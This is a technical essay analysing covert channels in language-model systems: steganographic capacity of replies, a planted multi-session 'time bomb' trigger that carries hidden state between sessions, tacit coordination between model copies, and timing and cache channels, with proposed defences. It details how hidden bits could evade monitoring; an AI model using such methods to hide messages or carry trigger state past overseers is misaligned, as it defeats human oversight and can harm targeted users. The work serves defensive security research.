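The first number came from the speed of terminals at the time. Many ran at about 100 bits per second, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as a common terminal normally printed it. The second has even less justification. The guideline cites the large cost of slowing channels that are built deep into a system, then says only that "it is felt that" rates below 1 bit per second are acceptable. It gives no reason for the ten seconds in the third. None of the levels depends on what the secret is or how long it is. They are best read as a compromise between security and the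 cost of fixing channels.

The guideline calls these rates "bandwidths", which Moskowitz and Kang consider a mistake. In engineering, bandwidth is the range of frequencies a signal occupies, and capacity depends on both bandwidth and noise.

Evaluators had to compare a channel's maximum rate with these limits. Gligor reports that other programs running on a machine can cut a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but he tells evaluators to ignore this because an attacker may find the machine idle. He also notes that the rates of channels used in parallel add up, although the official criteria did not require adding them. Both points also apply to language models. An estimate of how much information a returning output could carry should assume that the text comes back whole, and a session that loads twenty documents has twenty channels open at once.

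### What a reply can hide

Steganography is hiding messages in innocent-looking content. Language models are well suited to it because several next tokens are plausible at most points in a text. If two are equally likely, the model can choose between them using a secret bit instead of a random number. If the secret bits are encrypted, they look random, so the resulting text is just as likely as any other text the model might have written.

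Christian Cachin made this idea exact in 1998. He compared the distribution of ordinary texts, P_c, with that of texts carrying a message, P_s, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P_c‖P_s) = Σ P_c(x) log₂ (P_c(x)/P_s(x)).

If the divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical and no statistical test can tell them apart. In 2002 Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn used a weaker condition, under which no test that runs in a reasonable time can do noticeably better than guessing.

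Under Cachin's condition, a reply can't hide more bits than its own entropy, because the mutual information between a message and a text is never larger than the entropy of the text. How close a scheme can get to this bound depends on how it pairs messages with texts. The distribution of messages and the distribution of texts are both fixed, and a joint distribution that respects both is called a coupling. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) sets out two results from earlier work by Schroeder de Witt and others. Every perfectly secure scheme corresponds to a coupling, and the scheme that carries the most information corresponds to the coupling with the lowest entropy. The reason, which *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) also gives, is the identity

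I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

The first two terms are fixed, so making the joint entropy H(X,Y) as small as possible makes the mutual information as large as possible.

For example, suppose the next word is "large" with probability 0.9 and "big" with probability 0.1, and the message is one random bit. In the best coupling, a 0 always produces "large", while a 1 produces "big" one time in five and "large" otherwise, which keeps the overall proportions at 90 to 10. The joint entropy is 1.36 bits, so the word carries 1 + 0.47 − 1.36 = 0.11 bits of the message, well short of its entropy of 0.47 bits. Spreading a long message over many words closes most of this gap. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that the hidden bits per text can approach the full entropy as the blocks get longer, at least for sources in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones.

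Finding the exact best coupling is computationally intractable for large problems, so practical methods approximate it or use a different technique. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) treats a message of l bits as a number between 0 and 2ˡ. At each step, the sender divides the current range into slices, one for each possible token, with widths proportional to the tokens' probabilities. The sender writes the token whose slice contains the number, and that slice becomes the next range. Before each choice, the sender shifts the number by a pseudo-random amount that the receiver can reproduce from a shared key, which keeps the token probabilities exactly as the model set them. The message is complete once the range is narrow enough to identify the number.

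A token with probability ½ halves the range and conveys one bit, while a token with probability 1/16 conveys four bits. The average number of bits per token therefore equals the entropy of the distribution the token is drawn from. In Yan and Murawaki's tests, the method used about 100% of the available entropy with zero divergence, while an earlier method based on minimum-entropy coupling used 70 to 72%.

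They measured an entropy of about 5.9 bits per token for GPT-2, 4.6 for OPT-1.3b and 3.5 for Llama-2-7b. At the Llama figure, a reply of 400 tokens could hide up to

400 × 3.5 = 1,400 bits,

or 175 bytes, which is enough for a sentence or two of plain text or for 175 copies of the time bomb's state.

That estimate is probably too high for a chatbot, because the three models are old, had no training as assistants, and were continuing random web text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of next tokens a model chooses between. Its base-2 logarithm is the entropy in bits per token. They found that alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably, divides the branching factor by two to five. That removes between 1 and 2.3 bits per token and would leave the 400-token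 reply with roughly 470 to 1,000 bits. This adjustment is rough, because the two experiments used different prompts and sampling settings.

The most extreme drop they report is from 12 choices to 1.2, at the start of a reply. If a whole reply were that predictable, 400 tokens could still carry about 105 bits. The branching factor also tends to fall as a text goes on, so doubling the length of a reply usually less than doubles how much information it can hide. If the software always picks the most likely token, the entropy and the bound are both zero.

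The same reply can fall at either end of the Orange Book's scale, depending on how often it returns. If a reply carrying 1,400 hidden bits returns once a day, the rate is 0.016 bits per second, which is below the guideline's threshold for auditing. If one agent passes such a reply to another every ten seconds, the rate is 140 bits per second, which is high under the guideline. The guideline's limits suit channels that run continuously inside one computer. Bits per return is a more useful measure for text that comes back at irregular intervals.

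### What models achieve unaided

The entropy bound applies only to hiding information without changing the distribution of replies. A model that changes the distribution can hide more. For example, it could add any number of the invisible characters used in the time-bomb experiments, but ordinary replies contain almost none of these, and anyone who looks for them will find them.

The bound also assumes that the sender and receiver have a lot of help. In Yan and Murawaki's method, a separate program picks the tokens, and the receiver needs the same model, the same preceding text, the key and the length of the message. But a returning output often arrives without the prompt that produced it. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* also relies on an external protocol. The protocol lets open models of 8 billion parameters hide one meaningful text inside another of equal length,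 and a laptop can encode or decode a paragraph in seconds. In both cases, people use the model's probabilities to hide the message, so the results don't show what a model can do by itself while answering a question.

Salem and colleagues designed a code that puts eight bits into the content of a reply: the number of examples it gives, the industry of the first example, and how the examples turn out. GPT-5.2 got 98 of 100 replies right when they told it which bits to encode, but only 18% when it had to work out the bits itself as a side task.

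Mutual information puts these results on the same scale as the bound. If a wrong reply is equally likely to show any of the other 255 codes, a success rate of 18% gives

8 − H(0.18) − 0.82 × log₂ 255 ≈ 0.8 bits per reply,

while a success rate of 98% gives about 7.7. Both are far below the hundreds of bits that the entropy allows. The code had only eight bits to offer, so the experiment does not show the most that GPT-5.2 could hide. It does suggest that the model could write the code quite well, and that the trouble lay in deciding what to write while doing something else.

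### Eight sessions in a row

In Salem and colleagues' tests, the best rates for carrying all eight bits through one session were 81.1% for a prompted model, GPT-5.2 (high), and 90.8% for a fine-tuned one, Llama 3.1 8B. If errors in different sessions are independent, the chance of getting through eight sessions without one is

0.811⁸ ≈ 0.19 and 0.908⁸ ≈ 0.46.

GPT-5.2's chance is below one half by the fourth session. These figures also assume that every output comes back. If each output has an even chance of returning, the chance of eight returns in a row is 1 in 256.

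Errors within a single reply seem to tend to occur together, so independence is only a rough assumption. GPT-5.2 got 97.0% of individual bits right. If the errors were independent, it would have got all eight bits right 78.4% of the time, slightly below the measured 81.1%. The effect is much stronger in the code based on content, whose three parts were correct in 23%, 23% and 20% of replies. If those errors were independent, all three parts would be correct in about 1% of replies, but they were correct in 18%. The model seems mostly to have followed the whole scheme or none of it.

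Nobody has measured how errors in successive sessions are related, because each test covered a single step. A real chain would probably contain repeated mistakes. A model that misreads one company's late invoices as missed wages is likely to do so again when they come up later, and the second mistake does no further damage. That would make a long chain more reliable than the simple product suggests. But early sessions would be harder than the carrying tests, because a new chain starts with all 0s and only a bit that is already 1 is safe from a misreading.

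An exact match is also a stricter test than the time bomb needs, because a lost 1 can come back if an older document that still has it returns or if new material meets the condition again. A false 1 is a more lasting error, since under the OR rule each later output that builds on it carries it forward permanently.

Extra copies make this imbalance worse. Suppose each copy of a bit independently has a 3% chance of being wrong. If a session combines two copies by OR, it loses a true 1 only when both copies are wrong, which happens 0.09% of the time. But it turns a true 0 into a 1 when either copy is wrong, which happens 5.9% of the time. Moskowitz and Kang's database behaves the same way, because one abort cancels an update however many users vote to commit. In both cases, the 1s are reliable and errors mainly affect the 0s.

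Errors therefore push the state towards all 1s over time, so the time bomb is more likely to go off too early than to fail. Suppose seven of the eight conditions have been met, the eighth never is, and each session has a 1.5% chance of setting the last bit by mistake. The chance of a false trigger is about 11% after eight sessions and reaches 50% after 46. A defender who tried to corrupt the state by scattering random 1s through the company's documents would set the bomb off sooner.

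A sender can also use spare room in the text to protect the state. The nearest theory concerns messages passed along a line of relays joined by noisy links. *Capacity Scalability of Line Networks with Batched Codes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies links on which no code can rule out errors completely. If the relays work on blocks of fixed length, the achievable rate falls exponentially with the number of links, much as 0.811ᵏ falls with the number of sessions. If the block length grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of links, the rate can stay constant, because each relay can correct the errors so far before passing the message on. A much longer chain therefore needs only modestly more redundancy.

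Suppose a model writes each bit three times and takes a majority vote when it reads the copies back. If each copy independently has a 3% chance of error, the error rate per bit falls to about 0.26%, and the chance that all eight bits survive eight sessions rises from 14% to 84%. This takes 24 bits per reply, which fits easily even in the 105-bit case.

This kind of redundancy protects against damage to the text, such as a partial paste or an edit, but not against the model misreading the new material and writing the wrong bit three times. Misreading seems to have caused most of the errors in Salem and colleagues' tests, so better comprehension would probably lengthen these chains more than better codes would.

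## Does a small channel mean small harm?

Capacity is a long-run average, so a channel can have a capacity of zero and still deliver a short secret in full. Moskowitz and Kang give an example with no noise. The first bit takes 1 tick (one unit of time) to send, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and the nth takes 2ⁿ⁻¹. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks altogether, so as n grows without limit the capacity is

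C = lim n/(2ⁿ − 1) = 0 bits per tick.

But four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks, and eight arrive in 255. A cruder example of a channel with zero capacity is one that carries 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise after that.

### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang accept capacity as a measure for very long files sent over a long time, but not for short, sensitive messages. For those they propose a small message criterion, which states how much covert leakage a system may allow based on the message's length in bits, the time it takes to send, and its fidelity (how accurately it arrives). A ten-bit leak might be intolerable if it takes a second but acceptable if it takes a week. Designers can tighten the criterion when the secrets become more sensitive. Moskowitz and Kang give no actual limits, though, and leave the trade-offs with performance to later work.

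If one returning output a day carries the eight bits of Salem and colleagues' time bomb, the rate is

8/86,400 ≈ 0.0001 bits per second,

which is about a thousandth of the Orange Book's threshold for auditing. Under the small message criterion, the length is eight bits, the time is a day, and the fidelity is about 81% for the best prompted model. The time hardly matters here, because a company's financial troubles can unfold over months.

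The attacker also chooses the length of the message. Salem and colleagues point out that tracking fewer conditions shortens the chain of sessions, while narrower conditions target victims more precisely. A trigger with two conditions needs only one carried bit, which records that an earlier session met one condition, if the current session meets the other. A limit on message length therefore works only if the designers know the shortest message that does damage.

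### Strategic confinement

In June 2026, Schroeder de Witt argued that between capable agents the shortest damaging message may be a single bit. He keeps Lampson's customer, service and owner, and his argument has four premises:

1. Some capacity remains. The customer can't compute the bill herself or close every other channel, so the limit on leakage is above zero.
2. The service and the owner are strategic. The service can reason about what to send, and the owner can reason about what a message means.
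3. They have enough common knowledge that some choices stand out to both of them. Game theorists call these Schelling points. For example, two people who must name the same number between 1 and 100 without talking often choose 1, 50 or 100.
4. Some fact about the data takes very few bits to state and does great harm if it gets out, such as whether a patient has a particular diagnosis or whether a borrower is likely to default.

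Limiting the number of bits a program can leak does not, by itself, limit the harm. If the harmful fact stands out to both the program and the receiver, they don't need the channel to agree on what to leak. The channel has to carry only the answer, which can be one bit. A program with no strategy might leak ten arbitrary bits of a million-bit record, which would probably be useless. A strategic program can use its ten bits to answer the ten most damaging yes-or-no questions.

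Schroeder de Witt accepts the classical limits on information, which already allow for any code the parties might use, but he disputes the inference that a small leak does little harm. That inference assumes that the sender won't pick out the most damaging part of the data. He thinks this is a safe assumption for an ordinary program, which is no more likely to leak a credit score than any other fragment of the record. The assumption seems unsafe in Lampson's case, where the service's owner supplies the program and could have written it to leak the credit score. Language models make a narrower but still important difference, because the service can find a damaging fact in data its owner has never seen, so nobody has to choose that fact in advance.

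On his account, a capacity limit still supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The parties share too little to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Ordinary capacity limits often meet the entropy condition when the harm is spread over many bits of a record, but rarely when it lies in one fact. If one patient in a hundred has a diagnosis, the entropy of whether a given patient has it is only 0.08 bits, so even a one-bit limit is about twelve times too high.

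The entropy condition is also too weak as he states it. Suppose the fact is equally likely to be true or false, so its entropy is one bit, and the channel flips the answer 10% of the time. The capacity is then 0.53 bits, which satisfies the condition, but the receiver is right 90% of the time, compared with 50% without the channel. Elsewhere Schroeder de Witt requires the channel to carry almost no information about the fact, which is safer but amounts to closing the channel when the secret is one bit.

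### When the sender and receiver are the same model

A planted time bomb comes with its code, so the two sessions don't need to agree on one. Schroeder de Witt's argument is more interesting when nobody has planted anything. Two copies of a model may then find the same things salient just because they share weights.

There is some evidence that models can coordinate without communicating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gave more than twenty models multiple-choice questions on which players succeed by choosing the same answer without communicating, and compared the results with earlier human experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked just to pick an answer, models agreed with one another more often than people did. When asked to coordinate, they were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the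 Nottingham ones, where the obvious choice often depended on culture. Models from the same family agreed substantially more than mixed groups, because their answers varied less.

More reasoning did not help. Aharon and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b often wrote an elaborate justification and then fell back on a rule such as choosing the first of the options, even though their order was random. That rule would do little to help two sessions that see different documents. The games also provide a short list of answers, but a model looking for the most damaging fact in a file has to make its own list. The results make shared salience plausible but do not show that two sessions would independently choose the same secret.

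Copies of a model have the same weights, which can be more useful to them than a shared sense of what is obvious. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers. The PIN slightly changed the probabilities of the numbers the model wrote. An observer with the same weights and prompt template could try each candidate PIN in the prompt and calculate which one made the observed lists most likely.

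They discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. From about twenty of the remaining lists, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, though each PIN had 10,000 possible values, and 36 of the 50 were among their top five guesses. Other models were much worse at reading Qwen's lists. Warning the model that someone would audit its output for leaks reduced accuracy on an easier, five-way test from 79.2% to 44.0%, still more than twice the 20% expected from guessing.

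This result shows that a non-strategic sender is not enough to prevent a leak if the receiver knows what to look for. Qwen had no scheme for sending the PIN, but the receiver recovered it by adding up faint traces in the lists. However, the result doesn't show that a later session would pick up the PIN by reading the lists, because the attack calculates probabilities from the weights instead of giving the lists to the model as text.

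Using the same model on both sides also gives the customer an advantage that Schroeder de Witt's argument leaves out, because he assumes that an outsider cannot reproduce the conventions agents have learned. If anyone can run the model, the customer can prompt it to see what it treats as salient, or carry out the PIN attack herself to measure a leak. She loses this advantage if an attacker has added a secret key or a private system prompt.

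### Weighting a leak by its value

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that security theorists already knew that the harm from a leak need not match its size. The best reply to his argument comes from quantitative information flow, a field that has tools for handling this mismatch. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced g-leakage, a measure that uses a gain function g(w, x), which gives the value to an adversary of taking action w when the secret is x. The action can be a guess at the whole secret, a guess at one property of it, or, for a trigger, a decision to activate.

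Let π(x) be the probability of each secret before any leak, and let C(y|x) be the probability that the channel produces output y when the secret is x. Without the channel, the adversary takes the action with the highest expected gain:

V₀ = max over w of Σₓ π(x) g(w, x).

With the channel, the adversary can choose a different action for each output:

V₁ = Σ_y max over w of Σₓ π(x) C(y|x) g(w, x).

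The g-leakage is log₂(V₁/V₀). If no gain is negative, then

V₁/V₀ ≤ Σ_y maxₓ C(y|x),

and the base-2 logarithm of the right-hand side is the channel's min-capacity. The proof is short. For each output y, replace C(y|x) with its largest value over all secrets. Since no gain is negative, this cannot lower the sum, and it leaves that largest value multiplied by an expected gain of at most V₀. Adding up the outputs gives the bound.

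A one-bit channel has two outputs, and no probability is larger than 1, so the right-hand side is at most 2. One bit can therefore at most double the adversary's expected gain.

The bound covers every non-negative gain function and every way of using the two outputs, so it already allows for the adversary's worst choice. This answers Schroeder de Witt's objection that such models take the adversary's values as given, while strategic agents choose for themselves what to leak. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2024) develops a related measure for an adversary who wants to guess any function of the secret. The bound also applies to facts outside the data, as Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues show in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*. If a leak about one company lets an observer infer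 something about its supplier, the channel's capacity limits that leakage too.

The same channel can look harmless under one gain function and not under another, so it matters to allow for every gain function. Alvim and colleagues consider a cancer test that is right for 90% of people with cancer and 93% of people without it. If one person in 125 has cancer, an observer who only wants to guess correctly should guess "no cancer" whatever the result, so the test doesn't help. If identifying a case is worth 124 times as much as identifying a healthy person, the test multiplies the expected gain by 1.83, the largest factor possible for this test.

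### A trigger with one carried bit

Suppose an attacker plants a behaviour that makes an AI system urge business owners to buy a worthless coin, and one business in a hundred is desperate enough to buy it. Each sale earns the attacker $10,000. Urging a healthy business to buy earns nothing and costs the attacker $200 on average, because it may expose the scheme. An earlier session can pass on one bit showing whether the business is desperate.

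If exposure cost nothing, the attacker would target everyone and earn an average of 0.01 × $10,000 = $100 per business. The bit would not change this. With the cost included, targeting everyone brings in

$100 − 0.99 × $200 = −$98,

so an attacker without the bit does nothing and earns $0. With the bit, the model targets only desperate businesses, and the average is $100 again. The gain has gone from zero to $100, and no finite ratio can describe that increase.

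The theorem does not apply directly here because one of the gains is negative. Adding $200 to every outcome, including doing nothing, removes the negative value without changing how much the bit is worth. The bit then raises the expected gain from $200 to $300, a ratio of 1.5, which is within the theorem's limit of 2. The theorem therefore limits the bit's value to $200 per business, and its true value is $100. The limit loosens as the attacker has more to lose. If exposure cost $2,000, the bit would still be worth $100, but the limit would be $2,000.

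A customer cares more about her own losses than about the attacker's profit. Suppose each sale costs a desperate business $10,000. The theorem still applies if the gain function is this loss. An attacker who targeted everyone could cause an average loss of $100 per business, and the bit can at most double that. But this attacker would never have targeted everyone, so the actual loss without the bit is zero. The bound uses a blind attack as its baseline, while in practice the bit makes an attack worthwhile. The bound also limits only the average loss, and the one business in a hundred that is desperate loses the full $10,000.

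A ratio can also hide how serious a leak is. Alvim and colleagues describe a program that holds ten-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one at random. The chance of guessing the entire list rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. The chance of correctly naming some user's password rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances increase by a factor of 1,024. They suggest, roughly, that a leak is significant only if both the ratio and the absolute difference are large.

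To apply the theorem, a defender has to count all the bits that get through, and each extra bit doubles the limit on the adversary's expected gain. Moskowitz and Kang's zero-capacity channel can multiply that gain by 16 after 15 ticks, and the time bomb's eight bits can multiply it by up to 256. When there is noise, the defender needs the min-capacity, because the Shannon capacity can be lower. The channel that flips 10% of its bits has a Shannon capacity of 0.53 bits but a min-capacity of log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits.

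### Where a limit is worth having

A capacity limit protects a long secret well when having only part of the secret is useless. At eight bits a day, the rate that would be enough for the time bomb, a random 256-bit encryption key takes 32 days to leak. If the company replaces the key every week, the attacker never has more than 56 bits of it, and the chance of guessing the rest is 1 in 2²⁰⁰. Replacing it every four weeks would leave only 32 bits unknown, which a computer can search quickly. The protection depends on both the capacity limit and how long the secret stays in use, so Moskowitz and Kang were right to include time in their criterion.

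Limiting a channel's speed also helps protect large collections such as source code, customer databases and model weights, because copying them through a slow channel would take too long to be useful. A slow channel can still leak the answer to a question about them, such as whether a particular person is in the database. Before relying on a limit, a company should therefore check whether a short summary of a large secret would be damaging.

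A PIN falls in between. Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered none of twelve development PINs exactly from one or three lists, but recovered six from twenty lists. Limiting how many outputs an outsider sees before the PIN changes should therefore help, although three lists were enough to put one of the twelve PINs among the top five guesses. Any limit above zero gives little protection to a yes-or-no secret, such as a diagnosis or a planned merger.

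Limiting the channel's size is about as hard a way to stop most triggers as it is to stop yes-or-no secrets, because the receiving model already has the harmful behaviour and the returning text only has to activate it. A limit helps more if the harmful instructions must also travel in the hidden state, since even a sentence of plain text takes several hundred bits.

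## Can timing carry state from one run to the next?

A timing channel carries a message in when a program's output appears, so the text of the output doesn't have to change. For example, a service could answer "done" after one second to send a 0 and after two seconds to send a 1. Someone who later read only the text of the answer couldn't tell which was sent.

### How fast two delays can signal

If nothing disturbs the delays, the receiver recovers each one exactly and H(X|Y) is zero. The capacity per unit of time then simplifies to

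C = max H(X)/E(T),

where X is the delay the sender chooses and E(T) is the average delay.

Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, worked out the case of two delays, δ and 2δ. A sender who uses the short delay with probability p takes (2 − p)δ per symbol on average, so the rate is

H(p)/((2 − p)δ).

Using both delays equally often gives one bit every 1.5δ, or 0.667/δ. The sender does slightly better by favouring the short delay. At p = 0.618, each symbol carries only 0.959 bits but takes 1.382δ on average. That is the best choice, and it gives

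C = log₂((1 + √5)/2)/δ ≈ 0.694/δ.

If δ is one second, the eight bits of Salem and colleagues' time bomb take about 12 seconds. Adding longer delays, such as 3δ and 4δ, raises the capacity towards 1/δ but never past it, because the extra symbols take so long to send.

### A delay lasts only if something records it

A timing channel needs a receiver that observes the delay as it happens. A later session of a language model receives text, which is the same whether the reply took one second or two. The model also has no clock of its own, so it gets the time only when the surrounding software supplies it. A later session therefore can't recover a delay that nobody recorded.

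Software routinely records times. An agent that runs tests gets back a log with durations, its notes may carry timestamps, and a scheduler may count how often it retried a task. If any of these records enters a later session's context, the timing channel becomes a storage channel. The earlier session can influence these records, for example by running a command that waits.

Some of these records are easy to overlook. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the commercial model services tested exposed the server's own processing time, often in undocumented fields of the response headers. An agent system that logs those headers and later shows the log to a model would give the model those processing times.

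Once a duration is recorded, the channel's speed no longer matters, and its capacity is better measured in bits per return, as it is for text. A duration of up to a minute, recorded to the millisecond, has 60,000 possible values, or 15.9 bits. Ordinary variation in the machine's speed would make the last digits unreliable. If the sender can control the duration only to a tenth of a second, 600 values remain, or 9.2 bits, which is still enough for the time bomb's whole state.

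### Caches that outlast the session

Serving software sometimes keeps part of a session's working state. Processing a long prompt takes a lot of computation, so providers often store the key-value results for its opening and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that providers say they keep these results for about five minutes to 24 hours. A match, called a cache hit, makes the answer start sooner but should not change its content.

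A run can therefore leave a record in the cache that someone sent a particular text, and a receiver can detect that record by timing a later run. This creates a privacy risk when customers share the cache. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that the lookup key in such a cache depends only on the text, not on the user who sent it.

Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, timed 250 attempted cache hits and 250 misses, and tested whether the times differed. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache across all users. At least five providers made changes after hearing of the results. The researchers could often tell whether a known text was in the cache, but they could not work out an unknown prompt token by token.

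Later work shows that an observer may be able to detect cached text without measuring time. Providers often report how many input tokens came from the cache, because cached tokens cost less. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this number in *KeyPooling* to study relays, which are companies that pass many customers' requests to a provider. On the relay OpenRouter, one test account could detect another's cached text for 12 of the 28 model labels tested. On one route, the researchers recovered eight successive pieces of a planted target, 16 bits in all. If an agent's software feeds the cached-token count back to the model, the model receives information about the cache's state directly in its input.

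Sun and Xiao also used timing, but they measured the requests waiting behind a cache hit. A busy server starts the next job as soon as it can, so the time saved by one hit brings forward every request queued behind it. An attacker can place its own short requests around a test prompt and see when they finish. On one server running at up to half its capacity, a single test detected cached texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98. The advantage is the rate of correct "cached" answers minus the rate of false ones. Delaying only the hit to make it look like a miss therefore doesn't hide it.

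The reliable fix is to give each customer a separate cache or include the customer's identity in the lookup key. This reduces reuse, but perhaps not by much. Sun and colleagues estimated that costs would rise by 1.7 to 2.5% if customers shared cache entries only for the public opening of their prompts, such as standard tool descriptions.

Giving each customer a separate cache would not stop two of the same customer's sessions from communicating. If an agent can call the model service, one session could encode a bit by sending or not sending an agreed text, and a later session could read it by sending the same text and timing the response. That check puts the text in the cache, so the later session would have only one chance to read the bit correctly. None of these studies tested such a scheme.

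### What an eavesdropper can read

Timing also leaks information across the network. Most chat services stream an answer a few tokens at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of the packets. In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one to a model 100 times, and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic from 28 models.

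The best classifiers scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, where guessing would score roughly 50%. Most of that accuracy came from packet sizes. One type of classifier averaged 97.1% using sizes alone and 71.8% using timing alone.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, found a similar pattern in 60,000 exchanges with ten open models. Using all the traffic features, they identified the model 97.7% of the time. From timing features alone, they identified the model 66.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and the type of prompt 55.4% of the time, compared with 16.7%. They also estimated that the gaps between packets contained 1.68 of the 3.32 bits needed to tell ten models apart. However, they captured the traffic before it crossed the internet, which would have made the timing less precise.

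McDonald and Bar Or tried three fixes on versions of GPT-4o mini, which was both easy to attack and hard to protect:

| Fix | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random padding to each token | 97.5 | 92.9 |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2 | 94.8 |
| Injecting fake packets | 98.1 | 93.3 |

OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted padding. McDonald and Bar Or thought it probably made current attacks impractical, but in *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) recovered about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations despite padding and batching. They found full defences in only one of seven common ways of deploying a model. Their attacker first had to collect many sample conversations from the same application, which is feasible for a public service.

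These results for caches and network traffic show that a model's timing depends on what it is processing, even when nobody is trying to send anything. But they all concern leakage to an outside observer, and none shows a model signalling to a later session of itself.

### Noise, clocks and schedules

Kang and Moskowitz's two-delay example comes from their study of the pump. The pump stores Low's messages in a buffer and can normally acknowledge them at once, but a hostile program on the high side can let the buffer fill up by not collecting them. Each acknowledgement then has to wait until High removes a message, so High controls the delay.

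The pump's random delays follow High's average response time, so one slow response barely changes them, and even a short hidden message takes a long time to send. The design works because an acknowledgement has no content that could hide a message. It would suit an agent that hands over a job and needs only an acknowledgement, but it can't block a message hidden in the text of an answer.

Another approach is to add noise to every clock the receiving program can read. Hu developed this method, called fuzzy time, at Digital Equipment Corporation, which built it into a secure operating system for its VAX computers. Fuzzy time did not close the channel. Trostle (1993) analysed a model of the system in which the clock ticked every 20 milliseconds on average, and predicted a leak of roughly 50 bits per second, or about one bit per tick. A cloud provider can't use this defence against outside customers,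 because they have their own clocks. It is much better suited to outputs that return to a model as inputs, because the operator controls every clock the model can read.

Predictive mitigation delays outputs so that their timing carries only a bounded amount of information. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposed a component that predicts when each output will be ready and releases it on that schedule. An observer learns something from the timing only when a prediction fails, and the component then switches to a slower schedule. *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) extended the idea to services with many clients, where predictions can use any public information.

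For example, suppose a schedule starts with one output per second and doubles the interval after each failure. At most 11 failures fit in an hour, because the first 11 intervals total 2,047 seconds and a twelfth would bring the total to 4,095. There are about 2¹⁰⁵ ways to place up to 11 failures among 3,600 seconds, so the timing can convey at most about 105 bits. Without the schedule, a sender who could release or withhold an output every second could convey 3,600 bits, but even 105 is far more than the time bomb needs.

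Sun and Xiao make the same objection for shared caches, where the secret is a single bit. They gave the method an unusually good predictor and replayed it on their measurements. It could hide cached texts of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, but answers then arrived an average of 10 to 12 milliseconds later than with separate caches, so sharing the cache no longer saved the customer time.

### Random delay or a fixed schedule?

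Delaying messages randomly lowers a timing channel's capacity, and releasing them at a constant rate prevents the sender from controlling the intervals between them. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) includes both methods in a monitor for agents' outgoing messages.

Suppose a sender uses delays of one and two seconds, and a defender adds a uniformly random delay of up to ten seconds. A total below two seconds must have started as the short delay, and a total above eleven must have started as the long one. Every other total is equally likely under both, so the receiver learns the bit only one time in ten. The capacity falls from 1 bit to 0.1 bits per message, and honest users wait five seconds longer on average. But the sender can repeat the bit, and sending it twenty times gets it through 88% of the time. The sender can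 also use delays of one and eleven seconds, which the receiver can tell apart despite the random delay.

If the defender releases every reply exactly 15 seconds after the request, both original delays produce the same interval, so repeating the message doesn't help the sender. The sender can still signal by missing the deadline, unless the defender cuts off slow runs and returns something at 15 seconds regardless. Everyone then waits as long as the slowest permitted reply takes, which is why McDonald and Bar Or preferred fake packets to constant timing.

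Measurements on shared caches show that random delays may need to be much longer than the time difference they hide. Against an earlier proposal's noise, which had a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, Sun and Xiao's attack still had an advantage above 0.98 under load. To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, they needed average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, or 9 to 16 times the time difference they were hiding.

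A fixed schedule also has to allow enough time. In a small test of the calculations a model performs, Sun and Xiao released each step's results at a fixed deadline. With no spare time, the advantage was 0.98, because a cache hit left the processor idle, after which it ran faster and missed fewer deadlines. A margin of 2% reduced the advantage to 0.55, and 5% hid the signal. But when they repeated the test, some margins as high as 7% still leaked, so the margin must be calibrated carefully.

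*Mirage* (2026) points out that holding back the first token of a streamed answer is unsafe because the model can keep writing during the wait. The accumulated tokens may then come out in a burst that reveals the delay, so the whole answer has to be released at a constant rate.

### Removing or rounding the times

An easier defence for returning outputs is to keep recorded times away from the model. Software can delete timestamps, durations, retry counts and response headers before a log enters the context, while people keep the full version. This stops a later session from reading a delay, however carefully an earlier session timed it.

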